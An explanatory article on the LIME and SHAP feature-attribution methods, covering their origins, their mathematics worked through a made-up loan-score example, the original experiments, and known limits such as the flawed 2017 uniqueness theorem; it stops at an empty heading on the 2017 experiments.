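# LIME and SHAP: how two University of Washington methods work, how industry adopted them, and what they can and cannot explain

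## The problem of explaining one prediction

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Both take a single output of a model, such as the score a bank's software gives a loan applicant, and return a list of numbers called a feature attribution. Each number represents how much one piece of information about the case, such as the applicant's income, raised or lowered that output.

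*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, which divides credit using a rule from game theory. All five authors were then at the University of Washington in Seattle. In *Explainable AI for Science and Medicine*, a talk he gave as a doctoral student, Lundberg said the SHAP software was already very widely used in industry.

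### Models, features and black boxes

A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. A lender, for example, might have records of ten thousand old loans, with each borrower's circumstances and whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. The trained model then takes a new applicant's details and returns a score. A feature is one input variable of the model, such as income in a loan model, a word in a program that sorts messages, or a patch of pixels in one that sorts photographs.

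Some trained models are short enough to read. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights can see how an extra thousand dollars of income changes the score. Others are far too large to read. A random forest combines the predictions of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, and no single tree accounts for the outcome.

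A model of this kind is a black box. People can query it for outputs, but they can't see how it works, either because its owner keeps the workings secret or because they are too complex to follow. LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, so the same method can explain models with very different designs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this includes designs nobody has proposed yet.

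### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually check a model by measuring how often it is right on examples they set aside before training. This held-out accuracy is a good test of whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but a weaker test of how it will do in use, because the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples and share its peculiarities.

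Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a classifier that was accurate for the wrong reasons. They trained it to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanations pointed to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern that would be useless outside this collection.

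To test the classifier outside the collection, they gathered 819 web pages for each class. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They trained a second version after removing many of the misleading features by hand, and it scored lower than the first on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). The first classifier's drop proves little by itself, because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways and the second version also lost almost 20 points. The reversed ranking matters more, because a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

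The test on the web pages showed which classifier was better, and a developer with enough fresh data can learn that without any explanations. But the right kind of fresh data is often unavailable when someone has to decide, and a low score on it does not show what caused the errors. An explanation that lists "Posting" among the main reasons for a prediction points to the cause, provided that the explanation is accurate and the reader knows enough about the subject to find the word suspicious.

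Training data can also leak information that will be absent or meaningless in real use. The LIME paper cites a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, so a model could score well by using the number. Accuracy may also measure the wrong thing. A recommendation system that exploits clickbait features may predict clicks more accurately but still drive readers away over a year, so its operator might sensibly prefer a less accurate model that relies less on those features.

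Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, it called an animal a wolf whenever the background was snowy or light at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, and the flaw was easy to see in a highlighted picture, so the result is evidence that explanations can expose this sort of shortcut but provides little evidence about subtler ones.

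### Local explanations and readable models

A global explanation describes a model as a whole. The weights of a linear model are an example, since they apply to every case. A local explanation covers one prediction. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, an early workshop version of their work, Lundberg and Lee (2016) settle for local explanations because nobody can briefly summarise how a complex model treats all cases, but its behaviour on one case is easier to describe.

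Findings about one prediction do not carry over to the whole model. A hospital's model may rely mostly on age for most patients while its output for one young patient depends on a single blood test, and an explanation of that patient's result will not reveal the general pattern. This matters because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, people use the word "trust" for two separate decisions. A local explanation directly helps a doctor decide whether to act on one prediction, but a hospital deciding whether to install the model would need explanations of many well-chosen cases.

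LIME and SHAP both produce post hoc explanations, which means they explain a model after it is trained and do not change it. The alternative is to train a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet with a handful of entries. Lundberg and Lee observe that a simple model is its own best explanation. A post hoc explanation of a complex model is separate from the model and much shorter, so it leaves things out and may get things wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they ask instead that it match the model's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained.

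Both groups argue against always using a readable model because complex models are often more accurate, especially on large datasets. The LIME paper adds that a linear model limited to five or ten features is no use for classifying text. That seems right, since thousands of different words may matter in text, but it is less obvious for a loan file with a dozen entries. Neither paper measures how much less accurate a readable model would be on the tasks it considers, and the LIME paper cites several readable models that other researchers had built for medicine. The case for post hoc explanation is therefore strongest where someone has tried a readable model and found it inadequate, or where the complex model is already in use and belongs to somebody else.

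### The two groups and their predecessors

Marco Tulio Ribeiro was a doctoral student of Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh, and the three wanted explanations that would help people make decisions about trust, such as whether to act on a prediction, which of two models to deploy, and what to repair in a bad one. Their first example is a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor compares that list with her own medical knowledge.

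Scott Lundberg and his supervisor Su-In Lee came to the problem through work on medical and biological data. Lundberg says that specific problems in medical machine learning, including how to support doctors during anaesthesia, prompted the work. *Pushing the field to the next stage* (2025), a profile of Lee by the Allen School, Washington's computer science department, describes one result, a system called Prescience that predicts a patient's risk of low blood oxygen during surgery and gives reasons for the prediction.

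Lundberg and Lee also hoped to learn about the process that a model imitates, a larger ambition than checking the model. In the 2016 workshop paper they explained a model of 2,000 decision trees that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, and they took this to suggest that many people had reported a couple's joint income as their own. The attribution supports the finding that marital status matters most to the model, but the explanation about joint income is a reasonable guess that would need checking against something other than the model.

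The two groups knew each other's work. The LIME paper thanks Lundberg for discussions and feedback, and the SHAP paper treats LIME as one of six existing methods that share a single mathematical form.

The game theory is much older. In *A Value for n-Person Games*, Shapley (1953) studied how players who earn something together could divide it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes his solution as the worth that a player can be expected to add to a group formed at random. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), at the University of Ljubljana, applied the idea to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, with features as the players and the prediction as the thing to divide. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. The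 two researchers therefore estimated the answer from a sample. Lundberg and Lee present their method as an extension of a 2014 paper by the same pair.

Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick published a related framework, Quantitative Input Influence, in 2016. Lundberg and Lee describe it as broader than feature attribution and say that Datta, Sen and Zick independently arrived at a nearly identical way of estimating Shapley values. Methods that explain predictions with Shapley values therefore existed before SHAP. Lundberg and Lee argued that the six methods belong to one family, proved which member of that family has certain desirable properties, and introduced faster ways to compute the result.

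Of the five authors, only Lee is still at Washington, where she directs a laboratory for AI in the biomedical sciences. The abstract of her February 2026 lecture, *From Model Explanations to Discovery*, says that explanation methods often struggle with complex datasets in scientific discovery, such as measurements of gene activity. Lundberg finished his doctorate in 2019 and joined Microsoft Research. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) lists both him and Ribeiro as members of Microsoft AI. Ribeiro's homepage places him at Google DeepMind, but its latest dated publications are from 2023, so the paper is probably more up to date. Guestrin is a professor at Stanford University and became director of its AI laboratory in February 2025 (Stanford HAI, *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab*, 2025). Singh is a professor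 at the University of California, Irvine. He also co-founded Spiffy, now called Envive, which builds language-model tools for online shops and lists him as chief technology officer (Envive, *Sameer Singh*).

### Dividing the credit for a loan score

A made-up loan model shows what is difficult about giving each feature a share. The model computes

score = 20 + 30·I + 10·D + 20·I·D

where I stands for steady income and D for low debt. Each is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The model also receives H, home ownership, and ignores it. The last term, 20·I·D, is a bonus that an applicant gets only by having steady income and low debt together.

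| Steady income (I) | Low debt (D) | Score, whatever H is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 |

Suppose an applicant with steady income, low debt and a home scores 80, and someone with none of the three would score 20. If we take 20 as the starting point, there are 60 points to explain, though a different starting point would change the figures. The problem is how to divide those 60 points among income, low debt and the home.

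One way to find out is to take a feature away. Without steady income, the applicant's score would drop from 80 to 30, a loss of 50. Without low debt, it would drop to 50, a loss of 30. Those losses total 80, more than the 60 points available, because each includes the whole bonus. The opposite approach is to start with neither feature and add one. Steady income then adds 30 points and low debt adds 10. Those gains total only 40, because neither feature earns the bonus alone.

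Adding the features one at a time does give the right total, but each feature's share depends on the order. If income is added first, it gets 30 points, and low debt gets its own 10 plus the 20-point bonus, for a total of 30. If low debt is added first, it gets 10 and income gets 50. The bonus could also be split in half, which gives income 40 and low debt 20, or in proportion to what each feature adds alone, which gives them 45 and 15. All four divisions add up to 60 points, and the formula gives no reason to prefer any of them.

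The score is the same with or without the home, so all of these schemes give it no credit, at least as long as credit depends only on how the model uses a feature.

The whole model fits on one line, but it is still unclear how to divide the bonus between the two features. Learning more about the model would not help, because the bonus belongs to both features jointly and a list with one number per feature has no place for a joint entry. The division affects what the applicant is told. Someone who learns that income earned 50 points and low debt 10 may conclude that new borrowing would do little harm, when losing the low-debt mark would lower the score by 30 points. Any method that reports one number per feature has to divide the bonus by some convention. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the applicant, while SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all the orders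 in which the features could be added, and the two can give different numbers for the same score.

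## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME makes altered copies of an input, records the black box's output for each copy, and fits a short linear formula to the results. This formula is the surrogate model, and LIME reports its weights as shares of credit.

### Switching parts of the input on and off

The surrogate needs inputs that a reader can understand, which a model's own inputs often are not. Many text models work on long lists of numbers computed from the words, and image models work on the colour values of single pixels. LIME therefore also represents the input as a row of ones and zeros. For a text, each position shows whether one word is present (1) or deleted (0). For a photograph, each position shows whether a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike, is kept (1) or greyed out (0). LIME turns each row back into a text or picture before it queries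 the black box, so the model receives its usual kind of input.

The original input is a row of ones, and each perturbation changes some of them to zeros. Ribeiro's April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, uses the sentence "I hate this movie" and altered copies such as "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". If the model calls a copy negative exactly when it contains "hate", the surrogate will put almost all its weight on that word.

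By default, the LIME software divides each numerical column into quartiles, four bands that hold equal numbers of values, because a number such as income can't be removed from a loan file like a word from a sentence. Garreau and von Luxburg describe this default in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). A 1 means that the copy's income falls in the same quartile as the applicant's, and a 0 means that it falls in a different one.

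### From altered copies to a short list of weights

To make each copy, LIME picks at random how many parts to keep and then which ones. It makes thousands of copies and runs the black box on each one. Because the copies are random, a second run on the same prediction can give somewhat different weights.

Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each copy z of an input x gets the weight

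π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls. An unaltered copy has weight 1. A copy at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at twice that distance has weight 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest different measures of distance for text and for images, and they leave σ for the user to set.

LIME then looks for the surrogate g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

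L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the black box. For each copy, it squares the difference between the two outputs and multiplies the result by the copy's weight, so an error close to the original counts more than the same error far away. Ω penalizes surrogates that are hard to read. In the 2016 version, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations.

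Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every possible set of K features, and a text with 100 different words has about 17 trillion sets of ten. LIME instead approximates the best set with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. When the penalty is high, every weight is zero, and as it falls, features enter the formula one after another. LIME keeps K features chosen this way and discards the rest. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected features, so LIME fits them again by weighted least squares without the penalty.

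The software differs from this procedure in places. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME, notes that the software's default for the final fit is ridge regression, which also pulls weights towards zero. The *lime package* page of the LIME documentation lists several ways of choosing features besides the Lasso. Two people who say they used LIME may therefore have run different procedures.

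The time an explanation takes depends on the number of copies and on how quickly the black box makes a prediction for each one. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

The surrogate's weights predict how the model's output will change when words are removed, and anyone with access to the model can check those predictions. In his blog post, Ribeiro explains why a random forest gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The surrogate assigned 0.14 of this to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message header. Deleting the two words should therefore have lowered the probability to 0.31, and Ribeiro reports that the actual result was close.

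### The loan applicant

The loan model from the previous section scores an applicant as 20 + 30·I + 10·D + 20·I·D, where I is steady income and D here is low debt. Home ownership, H, doesn't affect the score. The applicant has all three and scores 80. Three features allow only eight possible copies of the applicant, so we can use each once instead of sampling.

Suppose first that all eight count equally. The best linear fit is

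surrogate score = 15 + 40·I + 20·D + 0·H

Income gets a weight of 40 because it adds 30 points by itself and another 20 when low debt is also present, as it is in half of the copies. Low debt gets 20, which is 10 by itself plus half of the same bonus. The surrogate predicts 75 for the applicant, while the model predicts 80, and it is also off by 5 points on each of the other seven copies. No linear formula can have a smaller error on all eight, because the bonus depends on both features together and a linear formula can only add their separate effects.

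A narrower kernel gives more weight to copies that differ from the applicant in only one feature. In the table, the distance is the square root of the number of features switched off.

| Kernel width σ | Weight of a copy with one feature off | Income | Low debt | Home | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| 1.3 | 0.55 | 42.9 | 22.9 | 0 | 77.5 |
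| 0.7 | 0.13 | 47.7 | 27.7 | 0 | 79.7 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |

As the kernel narrows, copies with low debt make up more of the total weight, so income gets more of the bonus. The same happens to low debt, and in the end each gets all of it. The weights, 50 and 30, equal how much the applicant's prediction would fall if only that feature were lost. The surrogate now matches the model for the applicant and for every copy with one change, but it predicts 0 for someone with neither steady income nor low debt, while the model predicts 20.

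Every row uses the same model and the same applicant. An applicant who wants to know how many points they would lose by borrowing more needs the last row, which gives 30. The first row gives the average effect of low debt across all the combinations, including ones that look nothing like this applicant.

### What "local" means

A LIME explanation is local in the sense that it describes an average over altered copies of the input, weighted by how close each copy is to the original. The user decides which copies to make, how to measure closeness and how wide the neighbourhood is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent realistic alternatives to the original.

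The software's default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which is 1.3 for the loan model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) objects that a neighbourhood of this size "cannot be regarded as truly local". The formula in the 2016 paper supports the objection, because with this width it gives a copy with every feature switched off 17% of the weight of the original, however many features there are. A user could choose a smaller width, but *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that in real applications nobody knows the true local importance of a feature, so there is nothing to tune the width against.

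In a table of numbers, a narrower kernel may not help at all. Suppose a model adds 0, 10, 15 or 15 points to an applicant's score for an income in the first, second, third or fourth quartile. An applicant in the second quartile gets 10 points. The average over the other three quartiles is also 10, so with equal numbers of copies from each quartile LIME would give income a weight of zero, even though dropping one quartile would lower this applicant's score by 10 points. The software measures distance between the rows of ones and zeros, as *Explaining the Explainer* notes. In those rows, a poorer copy and an otherwise identical richer copy are equally far from the applicant, so they count equally at any kernel width.

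Photographs have a different problem because their explanations often need tens or hundreds of patches, and the image version of the software keeps each patch with a probability of one half. With 100 patches, the chance that a copy keeps 80 or more is below one in a billion, so practically no copy resembles the original. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes how a classifier may recognise nothing in a picture with half its patches missing. Its outputs then hardly vary from copy to copy, so the regression has almost nothing to fit.

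Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of LIME. First, switching parts of an input on and off cannot capture some behaviour. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The colour is spread over the whole picture, so the presence or absence of any one patch does not explain the label. Second, a black box may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, in which case no short linear formula will be faithful. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the reader the result. That is good advice, although the equally weighted loan surrogate reproduces 95% of the variation in the scores and still understates the effect of new borrowing on the score by a third. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the linear formula with a more flexible one and reports errors 64.8% smaller than LIME's on average, but this figure comes from the paper's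 tests of its own method.

### A few cases to represent the whole model

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure called submodular pick for judging a whole model. It chooses a few cases whose explanations together include as many important features as possible.

The procedure first explains every case in a collection. It then scores each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations, so a word that appears in a hundred explanations counts ten times as much as a word with the same weight in only one. It scores a set of chosen cases by adding up the importance of every feature that appears in at least one of their explanations, counting each feature once.

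Suppose "Posting" has importance 3, "Host" has 2 and "church" has 2. Two posts are explained by "Posting" and "Host", and a third by "church". The procedure first picks one of the first two posts, which adds 5. The other would now add nothing, so it picks the third post next, which adds 2. Choosing the most valuable addition each time does not always find the best possible set, but the total is guaranteed to be at least 63% of the best. The name "submodular pick" comes from the property behind this guarantee, that a case adds less as the chosen set grows.

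The selection can only be as good as the explanations it draws on. It also counts a feature as covered after one appearance, so a reader may see a case where age raises a patient's risk but never one where age lowers it.

### The experiments of 2016

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows how the model works, so Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough to read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words for any one review. They used LIME to pick ten words per review and measured what share of the words the model actually used were among them. LIME found more than 90% on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A rival method that deleted one influential word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word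 often doesn't change the prediction.

The result shows that LIME usually finds the right words in models of this kind, but not whether it gives those words the right weights. People also need LIME least for models they can already read. Later theoretical work also studied simple models. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), Mardaoui and Garreau derived a formula for the weights that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows, and showed that these weights are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reached a comparable result for linear models and elementary shape detectors.

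Another test included models that people could not interpret, such as a random forest of 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, along with any prediction that changed when those features were removed. A simulated user then had to judge from the explanation alone whether each prediction was trustworthy. The scoring, from 0 to 100, penalised both misplaced trust and needless distrust. LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7. A method based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, scored between 81.7 and 94.3 and came within about two points of LIME on the random forest. The word-deleting method scored below 60, partly because it gives no weights, so the simulated user had to distrust any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word.

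The experiments with people used the two newsgroup classifiers from the previous section. The original version had higher held-out accuracy, but the cleaned version did better on new web pages. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and said which would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six posts with six highlighted words per classifier, and 100 people took part in each version of the test. Most chose the cleaned classifier whichever explanation method they saw, but more did so with LIME than with word deletion, and more still when submodular pick had chosen the posts.

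Other workers tried to repair the original classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each looked at ten explained posts, and the researchers retrained a separate version of the classifier for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of those, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy improved on the web pages used for the final test, which the workers never saw. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so about eleven minutes of work went into each final classifier.

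The same exercise would be harder with blood tests or transaction codes, because most people would not know which ones to reject. The repair experiment also had no group that worked from a plain list of the classifier's most influential words, so it cannot show how much of the improvement depended on explaining individual posts.

### What a planted flaw can prove

In the husky and wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained the classifier to rely on snow, so they knew what the students should find. They asked each student whether the classifier would work in the real world, why, and how it told the animals apart. Three independent evaluators then judged whether the answers mentioned the background. Even without explanations, the ten pictures contained a clue, because the classifier's two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

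Success with a planted flaw is little evidence of how often LIME would reveal one that nobody had thought of. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so their trust might have fallen partly because highlighted pictures made them suspicious of any classifier. UC Irvine's report of a talk by Singh makes this deliberate demonstration sound like an accidental discovery. It describes a student's classifier that "seemed to work—at first" and turned out to be detecting snow.

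LIME did worse at revealing a flaw that the experimenters had not planted. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) studied a neural network trained to sort a collection of scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Earlier research had shown that many pages in the collection carry identification codes that give away the type, and that standard LIME explanations failed to reveal how much models relied on them. Telnoff and colleagues compared ordinary superpixels with patches drawn around each block of text. The text-block version ranked the code as the most important patch on 15 of 60 pages. On those 15 pages, the superpixel version placed the code among its top five patches only 5 times, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39.

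The comparison somewhat favours text blocks, because it counts only pages where they had ranked the code first. The explanation for the difference is still convincing. A snowy background fills whole superpixels, while a printed code takes up a tiny part of the page, and superpixels merge it with the blank paper around it. Even with text blocks, the surrogate reproduced only about 56% of the variation in the network's outputs, against 22% with the superpixels tested.

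## How SHAP divides a prediction among the features

When every altered copy counts equally, LIME's surrogate gives the loan applicant 75 points, while the model gives 80. SHAP's shares always add up to the prediction. SHAP divides credit using a rule from cooperative game theory, which deals with how to split a group's earnings among its players, given what each possible group of them could earn. In SHAP, the players are the features. A coalition is a set of features that SHAP treats as present, with the others treated as missing, and its value is the model's output in that situation.

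If missing features are set to 0 in the loan example, the empty coalition has a value of 20 points, income alone 50, low debt alone 30, and the two together 80. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in value when it joins a coalition. For income, this is 30 points if it joins first and 50 if it joins after low debt. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over every order in which the features could join.

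| Order of joining | Income | Low debt | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, home | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Income, home, debt | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Home, income, debt | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Debt, income, home | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Debt, home, income | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Home, debt, income | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Added to the base of 20, these averages give 80, the applicant's score.

Ten features can join in more than 3.6 million orders, but a feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it, so the usual formula groups the orders by coalition:

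φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks feature i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in the coalition, and v(S) is the coalition's value. The fraction is the probability that the features in S, and no others, come before i in a random order. With three features, it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-feature coalition, and 1/3 for the two-feature coalition. Income's share is therefore 30/3 + 50/6 + 30/6 + 50/3, which is again 40.

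### Why the bonus splits in half

Shapley derived this rule in 1953 from four axioms, conditions that he thought a fair division should meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are merged into one by adding their values, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

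The loan model shows why only one division meets all four axioms. Apart from its base, the score is the sum of three terms, 30·I, 10·D and 20·I·D, and we can treat each as a separate game. Only income matters in the first, so it gets all 30 points. Only low debt matters in the second, so it gets all 10. In the third, income and low debt are interchangeable, since each adds 20 points only if the other is present. Symmetry and efficiency therefore give them 10 points each. Additivity lets us sum the three results, which gives 40 points to income, 20 to low debt and 0 to the remaining feature. The general proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly breaks any game into pieces, each of which contributes only when every feature in a particular group is present. The axioms require each piece to be split equally among the features in its group.

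### The 2017 theorem and its missing condition

Lundberg and Lee started from a different list of three properties. They considered explanations made up of a base value plus a share for each feature present, the same form as LIME's surrogate. Local accuracy means that the base value and the shares add up to the model's output for the input being explained. Missingness means that a feature absent from that input gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition, the feature's share must not fall.

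Missingness has no effect on an applicant who has all three features. Home ownership gets zero because it never changes the score.

Consistency rules out some divisions that look reasonable. Dividing the loan bonus in proportion to what each feature adds alone, for example, gave income 45 points and low debt 15. Suppose the lender changes the model so that income alone adds 90 points instead of 30. Low debt still adds 10 points without income and 30 with it, but its proportional share falls from 15 to 12, while its Shapley value stays at 20.

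The 2017 theorem, that Shapley values are the only explanation of this form with all three properties, is false as stated. It rests on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young, which also assumes symmetry. Lundberg and Lee had included symmetry in their 2016 workshop paper but called it redundant a year later. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample that has all three properties. Their rule always adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution. For the loan applicant, adding income first gives 30 points for income and 30 for low debt.

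Restoring symmetry as an assumption corrects the theorem. Van Batenburg (2025) proves the corrected version in full in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. The correction leaves the Shapley formula unchanged, but anyone who relies on the theorem must now also defend symmetry.

### What the theorem leaves open

The corrected theorem determines how to divide the prediction once every coalition has a value, but it doesn't determine those values. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2022) write that "machine learning models are not coalitional games by default", so someone has to define the game first.

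Setting missing features to 0 was one such choice. Suppose we instead treat a missing feature as unknown, and that half of all applicants have steady income and half have low debt, independently of each other. The empty coalition is then worth the average score, 45. Income gets 22.5 points and low debt gets 12.5, which added to the 45 again gives 80. Income's share has fallen by almost half, although the model, the applicant and the axioms are the same.

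The uniqueness theorem does settle how to split the bonus within any one game, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that the variety of possible games makes it "meaningless". But they are right that the theorem cannot justify a particular set of SHAP values without a good reason for the coalition values behind them.

The theorem also assumes that each feature is either present or missing. If features can instead move gradually from a baseline to their actual values, more than one method meets the four axioms. Integrated Gradients, a method for models with smooth outputs, moves all the features together and adds up their effects along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi compare it with the Shapley rule on a model that cubes the sum of two features. For features of 5 and 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 216. The Shapley rule assigns 170 to the first feature and 46 to the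 second, while Integrated Gradients assigns them 180 and 36.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP avoids calculating the value of every coalition. It estimates the shares from a sample of coalitions by running LIME's regression with a different weighting. It drops the penalty on long explanations and gives each altered copy z′ the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where M is the number of features, |z′| is the number present in the copy, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of different coalitions of that size. This weighting is the Shapley kernel.

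With ten features, a copy that keeps nine of them has a weight of 0.1, as does a copy that keeps only one. A copy that keeps five has a seventieth of that weight. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as a copy gets less like the original. SHAP is therefore local in that it explains one prediction, but it does not concentrate on inputs close to the original.

For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on those two copies would outweigh the errors on all the others, so the fitted formula has to match the model exactly on both. To avoid computing with infinity, a program can treat the two matches as fixed conditions and solve for the remaining numbers.

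In the loan example, LIME's equally weighted surrogate was 15 + 40·I + 20·D, which was off by 5 points on every copy. Kernel SHAP weights the copies with the Shapley kernel instead and gets 20 + 40·I + 20·D. This is exact for the applicant and for someone with none of the three features, but 10 points too high for anyone with either steady income or low debt but not both.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that LIME's regression, without its penalty, can reproduce several rules for dividing credit. Applied to the loan, their results give the following:

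| Copies that count in the regression | Base | Income | Low debt | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one feature present | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| None or one feature missing | 0 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| All copies, equally | 15 | 40 | 20 | 75 |
| All copies, Shapley kernel | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

Equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, a rule that originated in measuring voting power. It matches the Shapley value here because only two features share the bonus. If a 60-point bonus required all three features, the Shapley kernel would give each 20 points, but equal weights would give each 15 and leave 15 unassigned.

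While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee learned that econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988. Their contribution was to connect it to LIME and use it to explain predictions.

### Six methods in one family

Lundberg and Lee unified six methods, three of which already used Shapley values. Those three are Shapley regression values, which requires a separate model for each subset of features; Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley sampling; and Quantitative Input Influence. The other three are LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT traces the difference between a neural network's output and a reference output back through the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all the reference activations set to zero.

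All six methods produce a base value and one number per feature, but any list of feature scores can be written in this form. The more substantial claim, that LIME and DeepLIFT approximate Shapley values, holds only under certain conditions. DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the features are independent of each other and the network is linear. LIME needs the Shapley kernel and, for tables of numbers, a different way of making its altered copies. By default, it replaces a feature's value with one drawn from another quartile. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value.

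Their 2020 paper gives a broader classification, sorting 26 methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The uniqueness theorem concerns only how the methods summarise influence.

Deep SHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks that builds on DeepLIFT. Some steps in a network, such as taking a weighted sum or picking the largest of several numbers, have Shapley values that are easy to calculate exactly. Deep SHAP uses these values in place of DeepLIFT's intuitively chosen rules and combines them step by step from the output back to the inputs. The result can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1, with baselines of 0. If the network multiplies the first two before the third, Deep SHAP gives them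 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, whose Shapley values are 1/3 each.

### The experiments of 2017

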